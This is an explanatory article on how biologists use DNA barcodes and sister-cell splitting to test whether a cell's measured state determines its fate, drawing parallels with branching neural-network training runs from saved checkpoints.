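# Barcoded Cells and Branched Training Runs: Testing What Determines a Developmental Outcome

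## Background: states, fates and repeated trials

A blood stem cell can give rise to red cells, platelets or several kinds of immune cell. A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, begins training as a large set of random numbers and can end up in many different configurations that do the same job about equally well. Both reach one of many possible outcomes through a long series of small changes, and researchers in both fields have designed experiments to find out what determines which one. Biologists tag young cells with DNA barcodes, short sequences that every descendant inherits, and later check what the descendants became. Machine learning researchers save a partly trained network, train several copies of it further and compare the finished versions, or they train the same network design many times from different random starting points.

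In both fields, the *state* is what researchers measure or store at one moment. For a cell, this is its gene expression profile, meaning which genes are active and how strongly. For a network, it is the numbers that define it partway through training. The *fate* is the later outcome. For a cell, this is the mature type its descendants become, and for a network, it is the solution and behaviour that training ends with. It is hard to work out how much of the fate the state determines, and whether the rest comes from chance or from causes that nobody measured.

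### Measuring a cell's state

Nearly all the cells of an animal carry the same genes, and cell types differ mainly in which genes they use. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA, so counting a cell's RNA gives a fair picture of what the cell is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing does this for each cell separately. In the common droplet method, described in *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a device encloses each cell in a tiny droplet with a bead and chemicals that break the cell open. Most messenger RNAs end in a long run of one chemical letter, A, and strands attached to the bead catch them by this tail. An enzyme then copies the RNA into DNA and adds two tags, one that identifies the cell and one that identifies the individual molecule. Unlike an inherited barcode, the cell tag is attached after the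 cell is dead. The laboratory pools, amplifies and sequences the tagged DNA, then counts the tags to produce a table of how many RNA molecules from each gene were detected in each cell.

The table is only a rough record of each cell. According to *Data normalization for addressing the challenges in the analysis of single-cell transcriptomic datasets* (Cuevas-Diaz Duran, Wei and Wu, 2024), a typical mammalian cell holds between 50,000 and 300,000 RNA transcripts, and each has only a 10 to 40% chance of being captured, copied and amplified. Even in deeply sequenced datasets, up to half the entries can be zeros, some because the gene was silent and others because the procedure lost its transcripts. The table also leaves out anything that is not RNA, such as how tightly the cell's DNA was packed or where in the tissue the cell sat.

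A worse problem for studying fate is that single-cell methods typically destroy the cell and so yield static snapshots (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding cell fate*). A cell sequenced on day two cannot be observed on day six, and a mature cell on day six carries no readable copy of the RNA it held on day two. The standard method therefore cannot measure both the early state and the fate of the same cell.

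Some methods can measure a cell's RNA without killing it, but this is difficult. Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and colleagues (2022), in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells*, used a microscopic probe to draw about a picolitre of fluid from living cells, 85 to 89% of which survived. They sampled 68 cells twice, before and after a change of state, and got usable pairs of readings from 12. The method allowed four or five extractions an hour, whereas droplet methods process thousands of cells in one experiment. *Non-destructive transcriptomics via vesicular export* (2026) introduced engineered cells that export their RNA inside virus-like particles, which allowed daily readings of stem cells as they matured.

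One result from Live-seq also shows how conclusions can go wrong without the early reading. Chen and colleagues exposed macrophages, a kind of immune cell, to a component of bacterial cell walls and tracked how fast each cell switched on an inflammatory gene, *Tnf*. Cells that held more RNA from a second gene, *Nfkbia*, before the exposure responded more slowly. Ordinary sequencing data showed the opposite relationship, with the two genes rising and falling together. When the team checked the Live-seq finding in 91 cells with a fluorescent marker for *Nfkbia*, they found the same relationship, but the marker accounted for only about 11% of the variation in response. A single early measurement leaves open whether the other 89% came from chance, measurement error or some other property of the cells.

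### Ordering snapshots into a path

Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so biologists usually reconstruct development computationally, using trajectory inference. Cells in a tissue mature out of step with one another, so a single sample can contain every stage, and the sequence can be inferred without following any one cell. A program links each cell to the cells with the most similar RNA counts, forming a network that traces a continuous band of states. The researcher marks a starting point, and the program assigns every cell a position along the band, called its "pseudotime". Forks in the band appear to be the points where fates diverge.

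The method depends on the assumption that a cell's measured state contains everything relevant to its future odds. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, set out why some such assumption is unavoidable. They begin with a bookkeeping rule for the number of cells in each small region of gene expression space:

∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc

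Here c is the density of cells in the region, v is their average velocity as their gene expression changes, and R is the net rate at which cells appear there (by division or by entering the tissue) or vanish (by death or by leaving). According to the equation, the number of cells in a region changes only when cells drift in or out of it, or appear or vanish within it. A snapshot measures only c, so different guesses about R lead to different directions of travel for the same data. Even a correct v would be only an average, and it could be the same whether cells moved steadily in one direction or haphazardly in all directions. Regular cycles in gene expression can also leave c unchanged.

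The remaining obstacle is what Weinreb and colleagues call a hidden variable, a stable property of the cell that influences its fate but is missing from the measurement of its state. Their candidates include DNA packing, chemical modifications to proteins, the cell's metabolism and its surroundings. They note that such a property may affect the RNA of at least one gene, in which case it is no longer hidden, and that DNA packing in particular constantly interacts with gene activity.

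Weinreb and colleagues' tests of their own version of trajectory inference show how much these gaps can matter in practice. On 200 simulated cells, the predicted fate probabilities correlated with the true ones at 0.96 when the method was given the correct rates of division and loss and the correct amount of randomness. With fivefold errors in those inputs, the correlation fell as low as about 0.77. They then applied the method to 3,803 blood-forming cells from mouse bone marrow and compared its predictions with laboratory measurements of what 12 groups of such cells turn into. When they left out one group whose published description newer studies had already put in doubt, the correlation was 0.91. That is a good result, but it only concerns group averages, and a group of cells that each have even odds of two fates can have the same average as a group in which half the cells have already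 settled on each fate.

In a simulation in *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* (2025), however, a widely used program drew a path through four separate clusters of cells with no development between them. Yang (2026) warns in *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* that the output varies with the choice of starting point, the density of sampling and the modelling assumptions, and that a path inferred from snapshots does not establish which cells descended from which. A fork in the band can also mislead, because cells may commit to different fates long before their RNA diverges, as Wagner and Klein (2020) explain in *Lineage tracing meets single-cell omics*. In the extreme case, no cell's fate is decided at the apparent fork. Wagner and Klein advise treating dynamics inferred from snapshots as hypotheses.

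### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

The usual procedure is minibatch gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of training examples, say 128 images, and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss on that batch fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

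w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) is the full set of weights at step t, g(t) is the gradient on that step's batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. Most training programs also keep a running average of past gradients and use it to smooth or rescale each step. That running average is the optimizer's memory, and it influences every later step just as the weights do.

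Training noise is all the randomness that comes after the initial weights are set. A program typically shuffles the training data before each pass, and two networks with identical weights will differ after the next step if they receive different batches. Some programs also crop or flip images at random (data augmentation) or switch off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step (dropout). Processors working in parallel may add numbers in varying order and so round them differently.

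A computer generates the random choices in a training run from a starting number, the seed, which the experimenter picks arbitrarily. One seed usually determines both the initial weights and the data order. Rerunning the same program with the same seed, on hardware that rounds consistently, produces the same network. Apart from the hardware effects, then, the randomness in a training run can be repeated exactly, unlike the random movement of molecules in a cell.

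At any point in training, the researcher can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network. For continuing the run, a checkpoint is complete only if it includes the optimizer's memory as well as the weights. Checkpoints also make it possible to fine-tune a pretrained network, one that has already had long training on broad data, by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, but the data order still varies, and many tasks need a new output layer whose weights start at random.

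Unlike a cell, a network is not harmed when its state is read, so a researcher can record both the state and the fate of the same network and copy the state exactly as often as needed. Some variables can still be hidden, because researchers often describe a network by a summary such as its accuracy, and two networks with equal accuracy can differ in ways that affect what they later become. A complete checkpoint still contains whatever the summary omits.

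### Undecided or already committed

Suppose a population of young cells all share one measured state, and a week later half of their descendants are type A and half are type B. Each cell may have been undecided, with even odds of going either way, until events during the week determined its fate. Or half the cells may already have been committed to A and half to B, through a hidden variable that RNA counts miss. A snapshot and the final tally look the same in both cases. A better measurement at the start would have improved the forecast only if the cells were already committed, and the right one would then have made it nearly perfect.

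A second trial from the same starting point separates the two. Let p be one cell's probability of becoming type A. A single trial on many cells reveals only the average of p, here one half. If each cell could run through its development twice, the two outcomes would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and across a population whose average is one half this works out to

share of matching pairs = 1/2 + 2 · Var(p)

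where Var(p), the variance of p, measures how much the odds differ from cell to cell. When every cell has even odds the variance is zero, and half the pairs match by luck alone. When every cell is committed, p is always 0 or 1, the variance is 1/4, and all the pairs match. In-between cases give in-between answers. If half the cells lean 90% towards A and the other half lean 90% towards B, 82% of the pairs match. The count of matches shows how much the hidden variable matters, though it gives no clue to what the hidden variable is.

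Biologists cannot rerun a cell's development from the same starting state, so they compare separated sister cells instead. A clone is the set of all cells descended from one barcoded ancestor, and sister cells are members of the same clone. Soon after the ancestor divides, the experimenter moves some sisters into a different dish and compares what each group becomes. Sisters are only approximate copies, so if they already differed when the experimenter split them, a difference in their fates will look like chance. Matching fates will look like commitment if the sisters kept sharing signals or surroundings after the split.

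With networks, researchers can branch a checkpoint by copying it and continuing the copies as separate runs under different training noise. Since the copies start out identical, any difference between the finished networks comes from the noise, and repeating this with checkpoints from earlier and later in the run shows roughly when the outcome became fixed. Researchers can compare what the finished networks do, or measure the error barrier between them, which is the rise in error along a straight line from one set of weights to the other.

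Researchers also train one architecture from independent seeds, with the same dataset and procedure. These runs show which fates the recipe produces and how often, much like the tally of A and B cells. A single seed normally sets both the initial weights and the data order, so researchers can't tell which of them caused a difference between two runs. To find out, they have to vary the two separately or branch a run from a checkpoint.

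## Barcoding cells to record both state and fate

Sequencing kills the cell, so barcoding experiments measure the early state in one member of a clone and the fate in another. The experimenter lets each barcoded cell divide a few times, sequences some of the descendants immediately and leaves the others to mature. A mature cell with the same barcode as an early cell shows what became of the early cell's sisters.

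According to the review *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research*, the first barcoding studies, on blood stem cells and the cerebral cortex, had only about 100 different sequences to work with. Later libraries contain thousands to millions, and some newer ones work with single-cell RNA sequencing, so researchers can read a cell's barcode and its gene expression together. In *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (2020), Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues used one of these, LARRY (short for "lineage and RNA recovery"), to follow mouse blood cells.

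### How LARRY works

The barcode is a random sequence of 28 DNA letters near the end of a gene for green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that makes cells glow. An engineered virus inserts this gene into the cell's own DNA. The cell and its descendants keep copying the gene into messenger RNA, so the droplet method reads the barcode along with thousands of other transcripts.

Four letters in 28 positions allow about 7 × 10^16 barcodes, and the library that Weinreb and colleagues made contains about 500,000 of them. Two barcodes in the library differ at about 21 of the 28 positions on average, and the library uses so few of the possible barcodes that misreading a letter or two will not turn one into another.

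A more serious problem is that two unrelated cells may pick up the same barcode, which researchers call a collision. If n cells each take one barcode at random from a library of N equally common ones, the chance that a given cell shares its barcode with at least one other is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^(n−1) ≈ (n − 1)/N

With 5,000 labelled cells and 500,000 barcodes, this comes to about 1%, or roughly 50 cells in 25 false pairs. A library of 100 barcodes would reach the same 1% with only two labelled cells. The analysis treats the descendants of both cells in a false pair as one clone. If one cell made red cells and the other made neutrophils, a type of immune cell, the data would show a single ancestor with two fates. Collisions therefore make fate look less determined than it is. In real libraries, collisions are somewhat more frequent than the formula predicts, because some barcodes are more common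 than others and two cells are more likely to receive the same one.

Weinreb and colleagues took stem and progenitor cells (the partly specialised cells that stem cells give rise to) from mouse bone marrow, labelled them and grew them for two days in conditions that allow many blood types to develop. The cells divided about three times in those two days, so one labelled cell could become a clone of about eight. The team then sequenced half of the cells and returned the other half to culture, sampling it on days four and six. In another version, they transplanted the remaining cells into mice and later recovered the descendants.

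The two-day wait is a compromise between giving each labelled cell time to divide and keeping its descendants similar. If the team had split the culture at once, each labelled cell would have ended up in one half with no sister in the other. If a clone has k cells, each equally likely to land in either half, both halves receive at least one cell with probability 1 − 2^(1−k), which is 50% for two cells, 88% for four and 99% for eight. Waiting longer would raise this probability, but it would also give the sisters more time to become different from one another.

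The actual yield was far below 99% because cells die, some barcodes go unread, and each later sample contains only part of a clone. In culture, Weinreb and colleagues sequenced 130,887 cells and found 1,816 clones with members in both the early and late samples. In the transplantation experiments, they sequenced 182,173 cells and found only 817 such clones. That is about 72 sequenced cells per usable clone in culture and about 223 in mice, where many transplanted cells are probably lost before they settle in the marrow.

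### What a shared barcode can link

Two cells with the same barcode can both come from the early sample, both come from late samples, or come from one of each. A pair of early cells shows how similar sisters still are when the experimenter measures their state. An early cell paired with a late one links the early cell's state to its sister's fate.

Pairs of late cells show which mature types share ancestors. Researchers count the clones that contain, for example, both neutrophils and monocytes (another type of immune cell) and divide by the number expected if barcodes were shuffled at random among the cells. Two types that share far more clones than expected probably diverged late in development. By comparing many types this way, researchers can build a tree of fates. This analysis uses only mature cells, so it doesn't show what the common ancestor looked like.

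Experimenters can link early cells to later fates only if they can divide the cells and keep both portions alive. *Single‐Cell Mitochondrial Lineage Tracing Decodes Fate Decision and Spatial Clonal Architecture* used LARRY in blood-forming organoids, small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells. It was hard to remove half of an organoid and let the rest keep developing, so the researchers barcoded two separate batches and harvested one on day 4 and the other on day 8. Only 4 of 7,361 barcodes appeared in both batches, and the researchers excluded those. They could compare sister cells within each day, but could not connect a cell on day 4 with its relatives' fates on day 8.

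### How closely sisters resemble one another

The link between early state and later fate is reliable only if a sequenced cell resembles its sisters that survived. Weinreb and colleagues tested this on sisters that were both in the day-two sample. The median correlation in gene expression between sisters was 0.846, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the team grouped cells into clusters by expression, about 70% of sister pairs fell in the same cluster or the nearest one, and about 10% were far apart.

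The correlation is hard to interpret by itself. Two readings of the same cell, if they were possible, would correlate at less than 1 because each misses most of the cell's RNA, and even unrelated blood progenitors resemble one another because they use many of the same genes. The cluster figures are more informative. A tenth of sister pairs were far apart, and collisions affect only about 1% of cells, too few to account for those pairs, so some clones had probably begun to diverge within about three divisions.

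### How well early gene expression predicts fate

Weinreb and colleagues trained machine learning models to use an early cell's gene expression to predict the dominant fate of its clone, meaning the mature type most common among the cell's late sisters. The best predictions were right 60% of the time in culture and 51 to 52% of the time in mice. Models that used a few hundred genes were almost as accurate as models that used thousands more.

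How good 60% accuracy is depends on the mix of fates. If 40% of clones mainly produced monocytes, a program that always predicted "monocyte", whatever the RNA, would be right 40% of the time. Comparing scores between experiments with different mixes is therefore risky.

The wrong predictions could have several causes. Events after day two may have changed the outcome, or the procedure may have lost the RNA that mattered. The label may be unreliable for a clone with only one or two late cells. A hidden variable may have affected the outcome, or the sequenced cell may have differed from its surviving sisters.

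The sister comparison helps estimate how much that last problem matters. If the early state fixed the fate completely, the programs would have been right about 70% of the time even if the 30% of sister pairs outside the same or nearest cluster all led to wrong predictions. The programs did worse than that. This is only a rough bound, since small differences within a cluster can matter too, but it suggests that something else was limiting the predictions. To narrow down the cause, Weinreb and colleagues also made predictions from later samples and raised sisters in separate wells.

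### Adding a measurement of DNA packing

In *Single-cell lineage capture across genomic modalities with CellTag-multi*, Jindal, Adil and colleagues (2023) directly tested one candidate for the missing information, the accessibility of a cell's DNA. Cells pack most of their DNA tightly around proteins, and the regions that control genes work mainly where the DNA is loose enough for other proteins to reach it. ATAC sequencing finds these open regions by cutting out accessible pieces of DNA, but it does not read RNA, so it would miss nearly all LARRY-type barcodes. Jindal and colleagues solved this by copying the barcode RNA back into DNA inside the intact nucleus and adding short sequences around the barcode that the ATAC procedure recognises. With these and a further change, they captured over 50,000 times more barcode material and found barcodes in more than 96% of cells.

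The blood experiment followed LARRY's design closely. The team labelled mouse bone marrow cells with barcodes from a library of about 80,000, using several per cell, for an expected collision rate of 0.36%. They sequenced half the cells after 60 hours and the rest on day five, and divided each sample between RNA sequencing and ATAC sequencing. No cell went through both procedures, so they used sister cells to connect RNA with DNA packing, as well as to connect early cells with late ones. Among the 76,818 sequenced cells, they found 2,227 clones with both early and late members, of which 877 had cells in both kinds of data.

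The best type of program predicted the clone's dominant fate with 75.6% accuracy from early RNA alone and 72.7% from DNA packing alone. Accuracy rose to 86.5% when the program received RNA from one sister and DNA packing from another, significantly higher than when the two readings came from unrelated cells.

The 75.6% is not directly comparable with Weinreb and colleagues' 60%, because Jindal and colleagues took their early sample half a day later, which gave cells more time to show signs of their fate, and the mix of fates may have differed. The rise from 75.6% to 86.5% is more useful because both figures come from a single experiment. It suggests that DNA packing contained information about fate that the RNA counts missed, as expected of a hidden variable.

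Still, the size of the gain is uncertain. The combined test covered only clones with early cells in both kinds of data, and these are probably larger clones whose dominant fate is easier to establish. It also used two sisters for each prediction instead of one, which might help even if DNA packing added nothing new, because two noisy readings give more information than one. A comparison with pairs of RNA sisters would show how much of the improvement came from the second sister.

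Other results from the same experiment make it more plausible that the DNA carried extra information. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to DNA. Jindal and colleagues summarised the ATAC data by how accessible each factor's binding sites were, and a program using this summary reached 72.7%. A program using only the factors' RNA reached 63.8%. The procedure may have lost some of that RNA, or the binding sites may have opened before the RNA changed. Regions far from genes also predicted fate better than regions right beside them, so the early changes seem to have been mostly in distant control regions. A cell could have begun to prepare for a fate through these changes while its RNA still looked much like that of its neighbours.

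### CellTag and reprogrammed cells

Jindal and colleagues' method extends CellTag. *Single-cell mapping of lineage and identity in direct reprogramming* (Biddy, Kong and colleagues, 2018) introduced CellTag to study direct reprogramming, in which researchers turn one mature cell type into another without taking it back to a stem cell first. Biddy and colleagues converted mouse fibroblasts, which are connective tissue cells, into progenitors that can form liver and intestine. They used viruses to make the fibroblasts produce two transcription factors, Foxa1 and Hnf4a. Only about 1 in 100 cells converts fully, and many researchers had attributed this to chance, thinking that a cell rarely happens to activate all the genes it needs.

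Addgene's *Single cell tracking of lineage and identity with CellTag*, a guide from a nonprofit that supplies DNA constructs to laboratories, describes tags with eight random letters and six fixed ones. Eight random letters allow at most 65,536 tags, far fewer than LARRY's 500,000 barcodes, but each cell takes up three or four tags and the combination identifies it. Three tags drawn from 65,536 can form about 47 trillion combinations. If sequencing misses some of a cell's tags, however, the analysis may fail to match the cell with its relatives.

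The six fixed letters show which batch a tag came from, so Biddy and colleagues could label the same population before reprogramming, on day 3 when the treatment ended, and on day 13. Each new round of tags divides the existing clones into smaller ones, producing a family tree. LARRY's single label cannot show how the members of a clone are related. The team sampled the culture every three days for 28 days and sequenced more than 100,000 cells.

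Some cells converted successfully, but most reached a dead end in which they partly changed and then began expressing fibroblast genes again. The two groups already differed in gene expression by day 6. Related cells, identified by a shared day-13 tag, often had the same outcome, and subclones from a common ancestor converted at the same rate. Biddy and colleagues concluded that some cells are in a "privileged state" when the treatment begins, which determines the outcome for them and their descendants.

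Each subclone is in effect a repeated trial from a similar starting point, so the matching rates are good evidence against pure chance. They do not show what the cells had in common, though. It may have been the dose of Foxa1 and Hnf4a, which has little to do with the state of the original fibroblast. The viruses that deliver these two factors insert varying numbers of copies into a cell's DNA, and its descendants inherit them. In their own reprogramming experiment, Jindal and colleagues found that cells heading for the dead end produced significantly less of the two factors on day 3 than cells heading for success. But the same laboratory had previously described dead-end cells with high levels, so dose cannot be the whole explanation.

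The 2018 study sampled early clones only sparsely, so it had few early cells to compare. Jindal and colleagues therefore sequenced two-thirds of their culture on day 3 and followed the rest to days 12 and 21, which gave them 1,422 clones with both early and late cells. On day 3, RNA and DNA packing each predicted the outcome well, and combining them improved the prediction. In cells heading for the dead end, a control region linked to the gene *Vegfd* was already more open on day 3, but the team detected no change in the gene's RNA until day 12. Dead-end cells also multiplied quickly and acquired features of their own rather than simply remaining fibroblasts, so the team prefers to call them "off-target".

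An early difference that predicts a cell's fate may be only a by-product of whatever decides that fate, so the laboratory tested some of the differences by changing them. Biddy and colleagues tripled the yield of converted cells by adding *Mettl7a1*, a gene active on the successful path, to the treatment. In similar tests, Jindal and colleagues found that the transcription factor Foxd2 raised the success rate and that another, Zfp281, pushed cells towards the off-target state.

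### Natural barcodes in human blood

Researchers cannot put a virus into a healthy person's stem cells just to see what the cells become. Human studies with virus-delivered tags have therefore relied on people who receive modified stem cells as gene therapy, according to the review *Aging and Clonal Behavior of Hematopoietic Stem Cells*. Cells also acquire mutations naturally and pass them on to their descendants, so these mutations can serve as tags too. The most convenient ones are in the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy and carry their own genome. This genome is only about 16,600 letters long, and each cell holds 100 to 1,000 copies, so sequencing can cover it thoroughly. It also mutates 10 to 100 times faster than the DNA in the nucleus, according to the review *Single-cell genomics-based immune and disease monitoring in blood malignancies*.

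Weng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering cell states and genealogies of human hematopoiesis*, read these mutations in human blood-forming cells together with each cell's RNA and DNA packing. They used the mutations to draw detailed family trees of the cells. They found that clones of stem cells differed in how many mature cells they produced and which types they favoured, and that these differences lasted for months. The variety of clones fell sharply with age.

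Other specialists have challenged the trees. Lareau, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Artifacts in single-cell mitochondrial DNA mutation analyses misinform phylogenetic inference*, reanalysed the data and found that most of the mutation calls rested on a single DNA molecule in the cell. When they required two molecules, 87.8 to 99.9% of the links between cells disappeared. The mutations behind many of the links were also 10 to 20 times more common at the ends of the sequenced molecules than in the middle, a known sign of laboratory error. Lareau and colleagues then redrew the trees under the stricter rule. For sets of three cells, the old and new trees agreed 33.8 to 39.2% of the time on which two were most closely related, compared with 33.3% for random trees.

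Even a real mutation makes a poor label when only one of a cell's several hundred mitochondrial genomes carries it, because at division the mutated molecule goes to only one daughter. The other daughter and its descendants then look unrelated. Lareau and colleagues accept that mitochondrial mutations can identify clones when a larger share of the copies carry them, but they object to using rare ones to work out the detailed branching within a clone.

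Weng's team answered with a new filter for the suspect mutations, and Lareau and colleagues rejected this response in a supplemental note. *Nature* published the critique, as *Artefacts in single-cell mtDNA analyses misinform phylogenies*, and a reply in August 2026. Gao, Weng and colleagues (2026) developed a more cautious method in *Modeling mitochondrial inheritance enables high-precision single-cell lineage tracing in humans*. They model how the share of mutated copies drifts at random as cells divide, and use this to judge how much confidence to place in each part of a tree. In tests against virus-delivered barcodes and whole-genome sequencing, their method produced more precise trees than existing methods. They too found that clones become less diverse with age, which makes that finding more secure than the original trees.

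Natural barcodes have another limitation that better sequencing would not remove. Researchers cannot choose when a mutation happens, and a bone marrow sample captures a clone's stem cells and mature cells at the same moment. The comparison therefore links a stem cell's present state to mature cells that its relatives have already made. Repeated samples can show that a clone continues to favor the same cell types for months, as Weng and colleagues reported, but the stem cell's state may have changed since those mature cells began to develop. To find out what cells in a known state do next, researchers still need to label them at a chosen time, sequence some and wait for the rest to develop, which in practice means working with cultured cells or animals.

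## Splitting sister cells to detect unmeasured causes

Weinreb and colleagues' programs often failed to predict a clone's dominant fate from the RNA of a day-two cell, perhaps because many cells had not yet committed to a fate, or because the RNA counts missed something that already made one fate more likely. To find out which, the team grew sister cells separately and checked whether their fates matched more often than the early RNA could explain.

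### Predicting fate from a mature sister

The first check relies on the data processing inequality, a rule from information theory. Let S be the complete state of a cell at the moment of the split, F the fate its descendants reach in one dish, and L the mature state of a sister raised in another dish. If S contains every lasting influence on fate, and the dishes do not affect each other after the split, then F and L are related only because both developed from S. In that case

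I(F; L) ≤ I(F; S)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Someone who knew S could simulate a sister's development on a computer and base a guess about F on the simulated sister. A real sister therefore can't be a better guide than S. Chance events after the split happen to one sister and not the other, so they can only weaken the connection.

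Suppose that among cells with identical RNA on day two, half are 90% likely to become neutrophils rather than monocytes, and the other half are 90% likely to do the reverse. The RNA then gives no information about which type a cell will become, but guessing that it will match its mature sister is right 82% of the time. The sister's type therefore gives 0.32 bits of information, where one bit would settle a fifty-fifty question. If the RNA profile were the cell's complete state, the sister's type could not add any information.

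Weinreb and colleagues found the same pattern. In culture, the mature sister predicted the dominant fate correctly 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the early cell. In mice, the figures were 70% and 52%.

The early cell and the cell that gave rise to the mature sister were both only sisters of the cells whose fate the programs had to predict, so either may already have differed from them. The experimenter divided each clone at random, so on average both were equally close relatives of those cells. Differences between sisters at the time of the split would have lowered both scores, and the late score could have fallen further because the sisters had several more days to diverge.

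The late scores also put an upper limit on the role of chance. A perfect measurement on day two would have predicted fate at least as well as the mature sister did, so events after the split can account for at most 24% of the dominant fates in culture and 30% in mice. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors come from clones with too few mature cells to show which fate was dominant.

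The gap between early and late scores is harder to interpret because the inequality applies to the best possible guess from each source, and the experiment compared two actual programs. A neutrophil on day six is easy to recognise even from patchy counts because it makes large amounts of RNA that other cell types barely make, whereas the differences between day-two cells are subtle. The gap shows that the day-two cells had some property related to fate that the measurement missed, but that property could have been in the RNA that the procedure lost.

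### Agreement between separate wells and separate mice

Weinreb and colleagues also directly compared the fates of separated sister cells. Sisters in two different wells produced the same combination of mature cell types 70% of the time, against 22% by chance. Sisters transplanted into two different mice shared a dominant fate 71% of the time, against 23% by chance. If chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, both results are about 62. This similarity may be a coincidence, though, because the two results use different definitions of a match.

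A chance rate based on the overall mix of fates already accounts for anything that affects all clones alike, such as the growth medium. The agreement between sisters beyond that rate must come from something they share with each other but not with unrelated cells.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to sampling. If a tenth of a clone's mature cells are basophils and the experimenter sequences eight cells from each well, the chance of finding no basophils in a given well is 43%. Two wells with identical contents would often appear to have different combinations of cell types, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher than 70%.

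However, even perfect agreement between sisters would not prove that there was a hidden variable. Some cells have visibly begun to turn into red cells by day two. Their sisters in both wells will make red cells, and the early RNA explains why. To detect a hidden variable, researchers have to compare cells that had similar RNA at the time of the split.

### Counting mixed clones

The team designed its second test for this purpose, using 408 clones that each had at least one cell sequenced on day two and descendants in two separate wells on day six. The day-two cell shows the clone's starting RNA state, and the two wells serve as two trials.

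Take a group of clones with similar RNA on day two, each of which can make fate A or fate B. Let p be one clone's probability of making A in a well. The two wells end up with different fates, making the clone "mixed", with probability 2p(1 − p). Across the group, the expected share of mixed clones is

2E[p(1 − p)] = 2m(1 − m) − 2Var(p)

where E stands for the average over the group and m is the average of p. This is the counterpart of the formula for matching pairs, extended to groups whose average is not one half. It follows from the fact that the average of p² equals m² + Var(p). The first term on the right is the share of mixed clones to expect if every clone in the group has the same odds, and any difference in odds between clones lowers it.

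If half the clones have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, 18% of clones will be mixed, compared with 50% if every clone is undecided (p = 0.5). Half of that 32-point shortfall, 0.16, is the variance of p. Its square root, 0.4, is how far each clone's p is from 0.5. The shortfall therefore measures how strongly something other than the RNA state had already biased the clones, but it does not identify the cause.

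The same share of mixed clones can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on m. Suppose 32% of clones are mixed. If 80% of the wells in that group make fate A, 32% is the share expected when all the clones have identical odds, so there is no sign of a hidden variable. If the wells divide evenly between A and B, identical odds would produce 50% mixed clones. The lower figure of 32% means the clones might be an equal blend of p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. Without the day-two cells, researchers would not know which case applied to a clone.

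Weinreb and colleagues found fewer mixed clones than they would expect if cells with the same measured RNA had the same odds of each fate. This supports the result from the late sisters without assuming that a program can predict fate equally well from young and mature cells.

The mixed-clone test depends on how finely researchers group the day-two cells by RNA. If a group is too broad, the measured RNA differences among its cells add to Var(p) and look like hidden differences. As the groups get narrower, the 408 clones soon leave only a handful in each. Errors in the RNA counts cause the same problem as broad groups because they put cells in the wrong groups. Both tests therefore show that cells differed in a lasting way that was missing from the data, but not whether better RNA counts would have revealed it.

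### Patchy counts

Transcription factors are likely to influence fate, but cells often make only a few copies of the RNA that encodes them. If a cell holds five copies of one such RNA and the procedure captures 10% of transcripts, there is a 59% chance that it misses all five. At a 40% capture rate, the chance is 8%. Two cells with different amounts of an important regulator can therefore easily have identical counts.

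Averaging over many cells reduces this problem, but it requires many cells in the same state. Meng, Carrelha and colleagues, in *Epigenetic programming defines haematopoietic stem cell fate restriction*, obtained them by transplanting single blood stem cells into mice, where each grew into a clone. They recorded which blood cells each clone produced. Some made only platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Others made every type, including lymphocytes, which are immune cells such as B and T cells. The team then collected the stem cells from each clone. Stem cells from clones with similar outputs had similar gene expression, so the team measured RNA and DNA packing in bulk, on whole clones of stem cells at a time.

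The bulk RNA did reflect some of the fates. Genes typical of the platelet line were more active in stem cells from platelet-only clones, and genes typical of the myeloid line, which includes neutrophils and monocytes, were more active in stem cells from clones that made all the cell types. Lymphocyte genes showed no difference in RNA, but the DNA packing differed. Control regions that are open in developing lymphocytes were more open in stem cells from clones that produced lymphocytes. Promoters, where the copying of a gene begins, showed no such difference.

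Meng and colleagues linked the more open control regions to 102 genes. Stem cells from the different kinds of clone expressed these genes at about the same level, but expression rose in the earliest progenitors that lean towards lymphocytes. The control regions apparently opened before the genes became active. Since the measurements pooled many cells, the method probably did not miss the relevant lymphocyte RNA. This is the best evidence among these studies that part of a blood cell's tendency towards a fate can be absent from its expression of the genes for that fate.

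The difference in DNA packing was still detectable in the RNA. The open regions contained binding sites for a family of transcription factors that includes Runx3, and stem cells from clones that made every blood type had more *Runx3* RNA. A good enough RNA measurement would therefore reveal the supposedly hidden property, as Weinreb and colleagues had warned in 2018. A program working from single-cell counts could easily have missed a modest difference in one regulator's RNA.

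Old mice have more platelet-biased stem cells than young mice. To test whether Runx3 was a cause, Meng and colleagues used a virus to make stem cells from old mice produce more of it. Fourteen weeks after transplantation, the lymphocyte control regions in the treated cells were more open, the platelet regions were less open, and the cells had produced relatively more of the lymphocyte-leaning progenitors. These results support a causal effect of Runx3 on DNA packing and on the early progenitors. But the team could not tell whether the treatment led to more lymphocytes, because Runx3 also suppressed the production of mature blood cells in general.

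### DNA packing as the missing measurement

Meng and colleagues worked with stem cells months after their clones had started making blood. Jindal and colleagues' CellTag-multi experiment measured DNA packing in progenitors before the outcome was known. Adding these measurements to the RNA readings removed about 45% of the errors in predicting fate.

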